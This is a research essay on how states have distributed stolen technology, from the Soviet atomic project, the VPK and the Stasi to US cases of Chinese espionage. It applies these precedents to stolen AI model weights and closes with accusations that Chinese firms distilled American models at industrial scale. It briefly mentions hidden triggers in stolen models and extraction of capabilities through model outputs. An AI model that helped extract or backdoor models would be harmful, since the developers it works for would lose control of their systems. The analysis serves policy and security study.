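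Beria's methods made it dangerous to slow down. Yefim Slavsky, who supplied graphite for the reactors, had to appear before the Special Committee because the graphite was not pure enough. He said that he and his colleagues left feeling as if they had been standing on a stool with a noose around their necks. When a uranium plant failed to deliver in 1949, Beria gave its specialists three months to fix it and told them to start drying rusks, which meant preparing for prison. A manager under such pressure had good reason to accept higher radiation doses rather than miss a target. Secrecy removed another check, because health officials and local governments had no right to ask what the plant was doing.

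Production targets that nobody outside the project could question seem to have caused most of the harm, and Beria made those targets even harder to resist. The dates do not fit an explanation based on Beria alone. The worst of the dumping ended in November 1951, while he was still in charge. Workers' doses fell further after his arrest in June 1953, but by then the plant also had several years of experience.

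### From bomb designs to weights

A bomb design is useless without plutonium, so the design the Soviets stole had to go to whoever controlled the reactors and chemical plants. AI weights can be run as they are, so an intelligence service with enough chips and a few good engineers could use a stolen model without building an industry first. It would therefore be under less pressure to hand over what it stole than Soviet intelligence was. The Soviet case is a closer match for a state that wants the weights to speed up its own AI research, since that requires a working AI developer.

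Still, Molotov gave Kurchatov the files in 1942, when the Soviet Union had almost no atomic industry. Unlike the intelligence services, Kurchatov could tell which reports were plausible and what to ask for next. A state that stole model weights would also need experts, to get the model running and to test it for hidden triggers. An intelligence service might be able to hire such people, or borrow them for a few months, without giving up control of the model.

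Kurchatov's way of hiding the source would be hard to repeat with model weights. He could read a report, remember the important part and present it as his own idea. Engineers who loaded a foreign model onto their computers would quickly realize that their colleagues had not made it. A closer modern equivalent would be to give the engineers only the model's answers, as training data, without naming their source.

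The delay of 1941 and 1942 also seems less likely to recur. Soviet leaders had to be convinced that an atomic bomb was possible, but any government that orders the theft of a frontier model already knows roughly what it is getting. Weights stolen by accident could still be filed away unused for a while.

The arrangement of August 1945 may be the most useful precedent. Stalin created a new body, the Special Committee, put his security chief, Beria, in charge and left most of the scientific work to scientists, rather than moving the physicists into the secret police or leaving the project to the Academy of Sciences. A state that copied this arrangement might have engineers from an AI company run the stolen model under a security official who also controlled the spies. It would need a leader who could overrule every ministry, as Stalin could. Stalin's successors abolished the Special Committee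 on 26 June 1953, less than four months after his death and on the day they arrested Beria, and gave the atomic project to a new ministry.

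## How have other programs shared out stolen industrial technology?

The Soviet atomic project was a single user of stolen technology with one overriding need. By the 1970s, Soviet spies were stealing radars, computers, alloys and torpedoes for a dozen industries, and someone had to decide which ministry got what. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) made those decisions and handled espionage much like procurement. East Germany ran a smaller program on similar lines, and economists have measured what its industries gained. France and the Allied occupiers of Germany provide comparisons from democracies.

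### The VPK's order book

The VPK brought together the heads of the main defense manufacturing ministries. It coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons and ran the national program for acquiring Western technology. The fullest public account of the program is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper that names no author. It probably came from the CIA, since Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, told a correspondent in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that the graphics and style might look familiar. Many of the paper's figures appear to come from the VPK's annual reports, but readers have to trust the American summary of those reports.

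Orders began with engineers at design bureaus in 12 industries, who read foreign technical literature and asked for the documents or samples they wanted. The VPK ranked these requests, gave each one a budget and assigned it to one or more collectors. The KGB and military intelligence (the GRU) did the most important work and passed some of it to East European services. The Ministry of Foreign Trade, the Academy of Sciences and two state committees also collected. Each order named the ministry that wanted the item and often the Western company that had it. In the mid-1970s, for example, the Ministry of the Radio Industry asked for documents on the IBM 370 computer, and the VPK gave the task to the KGB. Soviet engineers used the IBM design as the model for their Ryad computers.

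The collectors delivered everything to a technical center and apparently had little say in what happened to it after that. The center logged the material, assessed it and sent it to the ministries. Research institutes and design bureaus had to tell the center every month what they had gained from foreign technology. Once a year, the VPK reported to the government and the Communist Party's Central Committee. It sent copies to the collectors, who could see which deliveries had been useful.

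According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's report, the VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year for purchases, roughly $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. In the early 1980s it issued more than 3,500 orders a year, and the collectors filled about a third of them. They brought in 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware and around 100,000 documents annually, and about 90% of the documents were unclassified. Military research projects used half of the hardware but only a fifth of the documents, so even a system built around requests collected many documents that those projects did not use.

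The Soviet intelligence services and their East European partners filled 60 to 70% of the completed orders, and about 90% of those that Soviet evaluators considered most significant. The GRU probably did better than the KGB for several important ministries. It filled about ten times as many orders for communications equipment as the KGB, and five times as many for missiles. The report explains this partly by the GRU's scientific orientation and its clearer understanding of what to collect. Most GRU officers had technical backgrounds.

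One of the most successful thefts involved documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter. Soviet officials estimated that these saved five years of development and research worth about $55 million. Such estimates may be inflated, because managers looked better if they reported large savings. The American analysts acknowledged this but still thought the totals were conservative.

Soviet industry was weaker at mass-producing advanced devices, so a separate program bought production machinery, often illegally and through Western middlemen. By the early 1980s it had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of microelectronics manufacturing equipment. According to the Pentagon report, this equipment did much to shorten the Soviet lag in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to between four and six. But Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote in 1994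 that the Soviet Union had trailed by 15 years. The two estimates may measure different things. The Pentagon also had a reason to emphasize Soviet gains. *Pentagon Sheds Light on How West's Technology Ends Up in Soviet Weapons* names Richard Perle as the official who presented the report, and he wanted tighter export controls.

### The Farewell documents

The United States learned how the system worked largely from Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated incoming material in Directorate T, the KGB department for scientific and technical espionage. His link to French counterespionage was a man named Prévost, who had helped him hide an incident from Soviet officials in Paris, according to *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024). The French code-named Vetrov Farewell, and he gave them about 4,000 KGB documents. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981.

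In *Duping the Soviets*, Gus Weiss gives a participant's account of what followed. He worked on the National Security Council staff and had suspected for years that Moscow had a master plan for acquiring American technology. The documents listed the Soviet organizations involved, their goals and their unfilled orders. They also named more than 200 officers of Line X, Directorate T's operating arm, stationed in the West. According to Weiss, Line X had filled two-thirds to three-quarters of its orders. The 1985 report's figure of one-third may be lower because it covers all collectors and counts only the orders filled in a single year.

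Vetrov could reveal so much because he worked where records of both requests and deliveries were kept. Centralizing these records helped the VPK avoid chaos, but it also let its enemies learn what it wanted from a single source. In January 1982 Weiss proposed that the CIA supply some of the requested items in versions that would look genuine and fail later. He writes that faulty computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. This account is less secure than the documents themselves because it rests on press reports and Weiss's own recollections.

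If Weiss is right, the recipients installed stolen goods without finding the defects in time. That strengthens the case for having specialists test stolen weights for hidden triggers, but they can do this only if the collector lets enough of them examine the model.

### East Germany's orders for chips

East Germany's foreign intelligence service was part of the Stasi, the Ministry for State Security. The service's Sector for Science and Technology, created in 1971, had about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988. Three departments collected information on different fields, and a fourth evaluated it. The evaluators recorded each item's date, source and keywords in a database called SIRA. They passed the material to organizations that might want it, usually state-owned firms or research institutes. The service also supplied the KGB, so recipients in both countries could use the same stolen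 material.

East German firms could request the stolen technology they wanted. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) retells the case of the one-megabit memory chip, which the historian Kristie Macrakis reconstructed from Stasi files. On 27 November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of the optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena, applied for documents and samples of the chip. His application received a number identifying the firm and the year it was due. During 1988 sources code-named Joker and Zelter delivered manufacturing technology, and the Stasi also obtained a sample chip. The computer maker Robotron had placed its own order and also received material.

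Zeiss had an unusually close relationship with the Stasi. The Stasi opened a branch office at the firm to supply it directly, and between 1977 and 1989 gave it material worth more than 8 million West German marks. Most firms had no such office, but they seem to have commonly submitted wish lists.

Sometimes the person who acquired the technology worked for the organization that received it. *Out of Sight* (2008), a study based on Stasi files, describes Gerhardt Ronneberger, a Stasi agent who from 1978 ran the trading arm of East Germany's most important microelectronics firm. In 1985 he paid the Japanese company Toshiba 25 million West German marks for the equipment and know-how to make 256-kilobit memory chips. Toshiba was later alarmed by publicity about its illegal sales to the Soviet Union and offered to return almost all the money if the East Germans destroyed the designs. Ronneberger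 had the designs copied, destroyed the copies in front of Toshiba's representatives and kept the originals.

The firms still struggled to manufacture the chips because the planned economy could not provide the extremely clean factories and reliable supplies they needed. One 256-kilobit chip cost more than 566 East German marks to make, while similar chips sold in Western Europe for the equivalent of 18 to 54 marks. East Germany began mass-producing 16-bit microprocessors about four and a half years after West Germany. Its officials also had political reasons to disguise their dependence. When Ronneberger negotiated to buy 50,000 chips from South Korea, the manufacturer agreed to print an East German company's name on them. A colleague of his let slip that the purpose was to save face before the Politburo.

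### Measuring the gains

Macrakis and the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson have drawn very different lessons from the same Stasi records. Glitz and Meyersson used the SIRA database to test whether industries that received more stolen information became more productive. They used keywords to assign the 189,725 items on record to 16 industrial sectors. Electronics and computers received by far the most. They also calculated each sector's total factor productivity in East and West Germany, which is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain. It roughly reflects how good a sector's technology and organization are.

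The economists then compared the flow of information into each sector with later changes in that sector's productivity gap between East and West Germany. This comparison alone could mislead, because the Stasi may have directed its spies toward sectors that were about to improve anyway. They therefore reran the test using only information from informants who were already active when the period began, and separately using the moments when informants suddenly stopped reporting. These versions gave somewhat larger effects than the basic comparison. They also found no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if only East Germany received the information.

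Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The size of the effect depends on how they model it. In the 2017 working paper version, they put the average productivity gap at 189% in 1989 and estimated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage, an effect they called modest. In both versions, they attribute most of the benefit to relatively few high-quality items and find the largest gains in sectors that were already close to West German technology.

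Macrakis argues that East Germany's program ultimately failed. Her book *Seduced by Secrets* concludes that the Stasi was good at collecting technology but the country was bad at integrating it. She blames the weak economy, but also a closed spy culture focused more on its own power. Science depends on people discussing methods and mistakes, which secrecy hinders. An engineer who receives a stolen blueprint can't ask its author why a step fails, and may not be free to ask colleagues either. A later essay, *Science and the Stasi* (Macrakis 2009), adds that every smuggled document reinforced the dependence on spying and sapped the drive to innovate. *The Seductions of Snooping* (Gudrais 2008) reports that Macrakis thinks East Germany would have done better to invest in innovation.

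The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because Macrakis asks whether a country can become a leader by copying, while Glitz and Meyersson ask whether East Germany would have fallen further behind without its spies. Their working paper estimates that without espionage, the productivity gap in electronics would have been 562% instead of 416%. A sector can benefit that much and still make chips that wouldn't sell at full price. The economists also found signs that espionage displaced East Germany's own research, which supports part of Macrakis's case. Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off—Until it Backfired* (2017) quoted her as welcoming their study. She thought the next step should be to study how individual firms used the material they had often requested themselves.

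That would help test her point about secrecy. The productivity figures cover whole sectors, so they can't show whether a firm failed to use a design because its engineers knew too little about where it came from or because it lacked clean rooms. The Toshiba case suggests openness alone was not enough. Toshiba provided know-how and attentive customer service, but the chips were still far too expensive.

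### French companies and captured German technology

The evidence on France comes mostly from memoirs and the press. Pierre Marion, who ran the French foreign intelligence service in 1981 and 1982, later said publicly that he had set up a unit to obtain secrets from foreign companies, including American ones. In 1990 journalists reported that French agents had worked inside the European offices of IBM and Texas Instruments and that some of the material had gone to Bull, France's state-owned computer maker. Historians have no French equivalent of East Germany's SIRA database to check this against, so it is unclear whether Bull had asked for the material. If the reports are right, choosing Bull was probably easy, because it was the obvious national champion in computers.

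The United States and Britain took a different approach to the German technology they collected after the Second World War. Public orders and thousands of technical reports document this program well. American companies lent experts to the teams that inspected German factories, so future users helped choose what was worth taking. In August 1945 President Truman ordered the government to publish scientific and industrial information from enemy countries unless national security required secrecy. The Commerce Department then sold reports on German processes to anyone who wanted them, so the government did not have to choose who would receive the technology.

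The Allies could publish the German reports because Germany had surrendered and they had no theft to conceal. But publication also helped foreign competitors. The National Technical Information Service later succeeded the office that had sold the reports. Forty years after the surrender, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's report listed the service among the places where Soviet collectors looked for American documents.

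The Allies handled weapons differently. The US Army took parts for about a hundred German V-2 rockets and brought over Wernher von Braun and more than a hundred of his colleagues, who knew how to make them work. The Army kept this group together under its own ordnance branch, so it both collected the rockets and used them itself. It did not need to hand them to a company that already understood them, because it had recruited the engineers too.

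### From wish lists to weights

Most of the well-documented handoffs began with a request, partly because the VPK counted orders and could hardly count thefts that nobody had asked for. A request also shows that somebody has a project, a budget and some idea of what to do with the item. An AI company that had asked for a particular model would therefore have a strong claim to it when it arrived.

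An intelligence service with an office inside an AI company, as the Stasi had at Zeiss, could hand over weights without vetting new people or explaining where the file came from. The company with the closest ties to the service might therefore get the model even if a rival had better engineers. A central commission like the VPK could overrule that choice, but it would need to know about the theft, and each official it told could leak the secret, as Vetrov did.

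Sectors close to the technological frontier gained the most from stolen technology. This suggests that a state would have its leading AI developers operate stolen weights, at least if it wants to build better models and not just run the stolen one. For an operator that only runs the model, the weights are more like the production machinery that Soviet factories used immediately than like chip designs. East Germany had the designs for Toshiba's chip but still could not turn them into a cheap product.

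## Who received the technology in US cases of Chinese espionage?

No Chinese equivalent of the VPK's order book has leaked, so the best public substitute is the record of American prosecutions, in which US officials have described dozens of thefts in detail. The officials identify the thieves more often than the people who used what was stolen. When Chinese state hackers broke into a company, prosecutors could usually name the hackers' employer and the victim, but they often described the recipient only as a competitor that would have found the files useful, or didn't mention one.

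Most of the state collectors in these cases belong to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, or to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The table covers ten well-known cases, dated by when US authorities first announced charges.

| Case | Collector | What they took | Alleged recipient | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangang (2012) | Walter Liew, a consultant, and former DuPont engineers | Process for making a white pigment | Pangang, a state-owned enterprise | Liew got 15 years; Pangang claimed immunity |
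| Sinovel (2013) | An engineer at a supplier, whom Sinovel recruited | Wind turbine control software | Sinovel | Jury convicted the company in 2018 |
| Unit 61398 (2014) | PLA signals intelligence officers | Nuclear plant designs, solar production data, emails on trade disputes | Chinese competitors, including state-owned enterprises | No trial |
| Su Bin (2014) | A businessman and two people in China | Data on military aircraft | Unnamed buyers | Guilty plea; 46 months |
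| Jiangsu bureau (2018) | MSS officers, hackers and insiders | Aircraft engine technology | A state-owned aerospace company (implied) | Xu Yanjun got 20 years, left in a 2024 prisoner swap; hackers not tried |
| Fujian Jinhua (2018) | Former Micron engineers at UMC in Taiwan | Memory chip technology | Jinhua, a state-backed chipmaker | UMC pleaded guilty; judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024 |
| APT10 (2018) | Hackers working with the MSS's Tianjin bureau | Data from more than 45 companies | None named | No trial |
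| Chengdu 404 (2020) | Hackers at a private company with alleged MSS ties | Source code and customer data | None named | Chinese defendants not tried |
| Hainan (2021) | MSS officers behind a front company | Maritime, aviation and other research | State-owned enterprises, for some material | No trial |
| Linwei Ding (2024) | A Google engineer | Designs for AI chips and data centers | His own start-up | Theft convictions stand; espionage convictions overturned, appeal pending |

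### Companies that organized the theft

Pangang Group, a state-owned steel and titanium producer, wanted the process that the American chemical company DuPont used to make titanium dioxide, a white pigment. China's government had made the process a priority. Pangang got it without a spy service, by giving contracts to Walter Liew, a California consultant who hired former DuPont engineers and made more than $20 million selling the technology. A jury convicted Liew in 2014. Pangang spent years arguing that American courts had no power over a company owned by a foreign state.

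Sinovel, a wind turbine maker, had been buying control software from the American company AMSC. It recruited an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, who sent it the source code. Sinovel then installed software made from that code in its turbines, including some in Massachusetts. Sinovel is the most firmly identified recipient in the table, because a jury found the company guilty and its turbines were running the stolen software.

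The Fujian Jinhua case looked similar but ended in the acquittal of the alleged recipient. Jinhua, a new maker of memory chips with little technology of its own, paid the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC to develop some. UMC hired engineers from the American company Micron's operations in Taiwan, and they brought Micron files with them. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. In February 2024, after a trial without a jury, a federal judge acquitted Jinhua, even though UMC had admitted the theft and Jinhua clearly stood to benefit from it through their contract.

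When a company organizes the theft, it receives the technology directly, without anyone in the government having to choose a recipient. If a Chinese AI company persuaded an engineer at an American laboratory to copy the laboratory's model weights, the company could be running the model before any ministry knew. The case against Huawei, the telecommunications company, may provide more evidence of how a national champion collects technology. Prosecutors accuse Huawei of stealing trade secrets, among other things, and it has gone on trial in Brooklyn, according to The Wire China's *Nicholas Eftimiades on Why the U.S. Doesn’t Get Spying on China Right*.

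### The army unit and the steel company

In May 2014 the U.S. Department of Justice (2014) charged five officers of Unit 61398, a PLA signals intelligence unit in Shanghai, with hacking five American companies and a steelworkers' union. The timing of the hacking suggests that Chinese state-owned companies stood to gain. The hackers stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building four nuclear power plants in China for a state-owned company, and later stole executives' emails about how to deal with that company. The contract limited what the Chinese side could do with the technology Westinghouse gave it, so the stolen designs could have helped it get around those limits. One of the officers also sent deceptive emails to managers at Alcoa about three weeks after it announced a partnership with a Chinese state-owned aluminum company.

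The evidence of a working relationship is strongest for a steel company that prosecutors called SOE-2 and journalists identified as Baosteel. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, Unit 61398 assigned a programmer, Huang Zhenyu, to work for SOE-2 between 2006 and at least 2009. His work included creating a "secret" database for intelligence on the iron and steel industries, including American companies. Other Chinese firms also hired the unit for information technology services. The unit seems to have served these companies much as a commercial contractor would, and a well-connected company could presumably ask it for more extensive work.

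Still, prosecutors relied mainly on the timing of the thefts and the usefulness of what was stolen. They wrote that the Westinghouse designs would cut any competitor's research costs, and that SolarWorld's production data would let a Chinese competitor copy its methods. Neither argument shows that a particular company's engineers received a stolen file. The database is better evidence of a customer, but we don't know which stolen files, if any, Huang's colleagues put into it.

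The arrangement may also be out of date. CSIS, a Washington think tank, writes that Xi Jinping cracked down on PLA units that appeared to be stealing commercial technology and giving it to private companies for cash or favors. In 2015 he and President Obama agreed that their governments would not steal intellectual property online for commercial advantage. CSIS's count of reported incidents dropped sharply after the agreement but recovered within a year. A PLA unit that stole weights today would probably find it harder to sell a copy to a friendly company, though the leadership could still order the same transfer.

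### Security services that collected for an industry

In 2018 prosecutors charged officers of the MSS's Jiangsu bureau, along with their hackers and insiders, with stealing aircraft engine technology. *How the Chinese Communist Party Uses Cyber Espionage* (Jensen, 2023) describes break-ins at aerospace companies in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon. The officers targeted companies that made parts for a turbofan engine used in American and European airliners. Prosecutors said a Chinese state-owned aerospace company was developing a comparable engine at the time.

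Xu Yanjun, another officer of the Jiangsu bureau, recruited people. He arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk at an aeronautics university in Nanjing, then began asking him for technical information. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he came to meet the engineer, and a jury in Ohio convicted him in 2021. Xu and the hackers sought much the same information, which suggests that someone building an engine had told the bureau what they still needed. Of the ten cases, this one most resembles a Soviet ministry placing an order, but no such order has become public.

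The hacking group known as APT10 took material from a much wider range of industries. Two of its members, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, worked for a technology company in Tianjin and supported the MSS bureau there. According to Jensen's summary of the charges, the group stole from industries including oil exploration, satellites, packaging and mining, and also broke into Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. No single factory or institute could have used all this. Someone in China presumably sorted the files and decided who should get them, as the technical center did for the VPK, but prosecutors did not identify the office responsible or the recipients.

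ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a think tank's report on Chinese economic espionage, lists defense contractors, an airline and an aircraft servicing company among the targets of the MSS's Hainan department between 2011 and 2018. The department's officers worked with staff and professors at a university and a college to find hackers, and linguists to interpret the stolen material. Prosecutors alleged that a university in Hainan helped with payroll for the front company, Hainan Xiandun, and that some of the stolen information was meant to help state-owned enterprises win foreign contracts, for example for high-speed railways. The universities therefore appear to have helped with recruitment and administration more than they used the research.

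Chengdu 404 was a private company whose hackers belonged to a group that researchers call APT41. Jensen links the group to intrusions at more than 100 companies and to a later campaign that stole hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property. Prosecutors alleged that one of the hackers boasted of his connections to the MSS. But the group also stole from video game companies for its own profit, so its choice of victims does not reliably show what the state wanted.

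Other private companies have also worked as collectors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers Who Work At Internet Security Firm* describes intrusions by staff of the Guangzhou company Boyusec at three companies in finance, engineering and technology. ITIF mentions Xu Zewei, who worked for a Shanghai network company while taking hacking instructions from the MSS's Shanghai bureau. Italian police arrested him in July 2025.

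Jensen tries to infer who used the stolen technology from what the hackers targeted. He argues that the thefts follow Made in China 2025, a government plan for advanced industries, and that the hackers in effect work for the country's technocrats. His argument fits the engine thefts well. But the plan covers ten broad sectors, including information technology, aerospace and biotechnology, so hackers who went after any valuable technology would often match it by chance. We could not tell from even a good match which company or institute received the files.

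### Thieves who looked for a sponsor

In other cases, people stole first and then looked for a buyer, an employer or a government grant. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, conspired with two people in China to steal data on American military aircraft, some of it from Boeing. Jensen says the conspiracy ran from October 2008 to March 2014. In his guilty plea, Su admitted that he wanted to make money by selling the data. State-owned aircraft makers were the most likely customers. China's Y-20 transport plane, which first flew in 2013, closely resembles Boeing's C-17, and Su's group stole C-17 data. But its designers could have imitated the C-17's shape from photographs, so the resemblance does not prove that they had Su's files.

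In an early case on the CSIS list, Fei Ye and Ming Zhong pleaded guilty in 2006 to stealing trade secrets from American technology companies. They planned to make microprocessors at their own company and share the profits with the city of Hangzhou and the province of Zhejiang. The local governments were therefore potential backers of the business, but they had not necessarily asked anyone to steal for it.

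Talent programs, which pay experts abroad to bring their knowledge to China, create a similar incentive. According to ITIF, You Xiaorong, an engineer at Coca-Cola, agreed to take stolen formulas for can coatings to Weihai Jinhong Group, a Chinese company. The company would employ her and help her win national and provincial awards. She and the company received millions of dollars in Chinese grants for a joint business. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021.

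Yu Long, who worked at an American aerospace research center, stole documents on military jet engines after applying to the same national program. ITIF reports that Chinese officials had asked him for documents from his work to support the claims in his application. According to CSIS, the state-run Shenyang Institute of Automation recruited him. The intended user was a research institute rather than a company.

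### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

Linwei Ding's case is the closest to a theft of AI weights, although he took no weights. While working as a software engineer at Google, he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train and run large models. This kind of knowledge would be very useful to an organization that had stolen weights but had never run a large AI data center.

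Ding intended the technology for two Chinese companies. Rongshu, a young Beijing company, made him its chief technology officer while he was still at Google. In 2023 he left Rongshu and founded Zhisuan, which planned to sell a system for managing large groups of AI chips. A Zhisuan document mentioned the company's experience with Google's platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". MiraclePlus, a start-up program, invested in Zhisuan for a 7% stake.

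In these plans, the state was mainly an investor and customer. The Wire China, which followed the trial, reports that Ding met a manager from Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai. According to Ding, Lingang would help invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan if the founder of MiraclePlus took part. Zhisuan's list of prospective customers included the state-owned supercomputer company Sugon, a research institute of China Mobile and a think tank under the industry ministry. Ding also applied to a talent program in Shanghai. But prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them.

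In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries a longer maximum sentence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said the evidence showed that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed, and on 20 August he threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

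Judge Chhabria saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He wrote that Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Two months earlier, he had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

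The acquittal is more striking because the law requires only a weak link to the state. Chhabria had ruled earlier in the case that prosecutors did not have to prove that a foreign government sponsored the theft or that the thief disclosed anything, Courthouse News reported. They only had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government, and the judge found that they had not.

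Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reported that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison. In October, ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that the Justice Department was appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges. By then the State Department had imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities. It accused Zhisuan of knowingly taking part in or benefiting from trade secret theft. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

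The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concludes that a commercial recipient in China is not the same as the Chinese government. That is right in law, but the two can be hard to separate in practice. If Zhisuan had sold its system to Sugon, a state-owned company would have been able to use Google's methods without receiving the stolen files.

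### What the datasets count

The two best-known datasets of Chinese espionage cases mostly describe who stole the technology. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former CIA analyst, has compiled 855 cases. Cooper (2025), in *Inside The Massive PRC Intelligence Machine Working On US Soil*, reports that Eftimiades attributes half of them to the MSS and almost 30% to the PLA. State-owned enterprises, universities, front companies and other collectors account for the rest. The MSS's share doesn't show how much stolen technology it kept. A state-owned enterprise that steals for itself is also the recipient, but what the MSS steals could end up almost anywhere.

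CSIS lists 224 reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Where it could identify the actor and intent, 49% directly involved Chinese military or government employees and 41% involved private Chinese citizens. Eftimiades attributes nearly 80% of cases to the two state services. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since a private citizen working for the MSS could count as a private citizen in one dataset and as an MSS case in the other.

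CSIS also found that the spies sought commercial technology in 54% of incidents and military technology in 29%. Jensen cites a third dataset, in which 32 of 90 Chinese cyber espionage campaigns between 2000 and 2020 targeted private organizations, most often in information technology. These figures are only partial evidence of who used the technology, because a commercial chip design can be useful to an army, and an aircraft maker may need a stolen military design more than the air force does.

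None of these published totals counts recipients, but the one-line entries in the CSIS list allow a rough tally. About two dozen of the entries up to early 2015 describe thefts for the benefit of a company. Some name the company, such as the carmakers Chery and Beijing Automotive, but many mention only "a Chinese firm". Three entries name a university or research institute: Peking University, the Shenyang Institute of Automation and an institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defense electronics company. Several entries on military technology give only China as the destination. None of the entries on state hacking names an organization that received the stolen data.

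This tally is crude, and some entries are imprecise. For example, CSIS says Sinovel stole source code and designs of superconductors, but the case was about wind turbine software from AMSC (short for American Superconductor). The list also leaves out more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits that American companies have brought against Chinese entities. Including them would presumably increase the share of recipients that are companies.

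### Why companies appear so often

Courts have tested few of the claims about who received the technology. Of the ten cases in the table, verdicts support a specific Chinese recipient in two, Pangang and Sinovel, and a judge rejected the case against a third, Jinhua. The cases against state hackers most resemble a state theft of model weights. Most of those hackers are in China, out of reach of US courts, so no defense lawyer has challenged what prosecutors wrote about them.

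Politics can affect which cases prosecutors bring. In April 2025, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved. Under the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that ended in 2022, prosecutors brought a series of cases against academics of Chinese origin, most of which failed. Trade secret law also gives prosecutors a reason to focus on companies, since they have to show that the stolen information has economic value, and the easiest way is to point to a competitor who would want it.

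A bigger problem is that companies are easier to catch, because they have to find investors and sell products. Google discovered the extent of Ding's copying after learning that he had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing, and Sinovel put its stolen software into turbines in the United States. An intelligence service that uses stolen code on its own servers does nothing as visible. In Operation Aurora, a series of attacks that Google disclosed in 2010, hackers stole some of Google's source code. ITIF reports that investigators traced the attacks to Shanghai Jiaotong University and a vocational school, but it does not identify anyone who used the code.

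Uneven detection could greatly skew the public record. Suppose 100 thefts supply 50 companies and 50 secret state users. If investigators identify 20 of the companies but only two of the secret users, the record will show ten corporate recipients for every secret one. Nobody knows the detection rates, so we can't use the two dozen company entries in the CSIS list to estimate the odds that stolen weights would go to a company. Weights would be especially easy to use in secret, because an agency that runs a model for its own analysts sells no product that the victim could buy and take apart.

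## Who in China already uses capabilities taken from American models?

The closest evidence about AI itself comes from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. American companies and officials accuse China's leading AI developers of distilling American models on a huge scale. If the accusations are true, these developers both collect the capabilities and operate the resulting models. The Chinese armed forces use models from at least one of these developers, mostly through other companies that adapt them.

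### The September 2026 advisory

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process. The targets included versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok.

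The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to make its Qwen models better at software engineering and customer service. Stan (2026) adds in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. The agencies also call DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

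Some details in the agencies' account are hard to reconcile. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the two American models weren't released until that August and September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, but OpenAI had published that model's weights, so Moonshot had little need for a covert campaign to use it.

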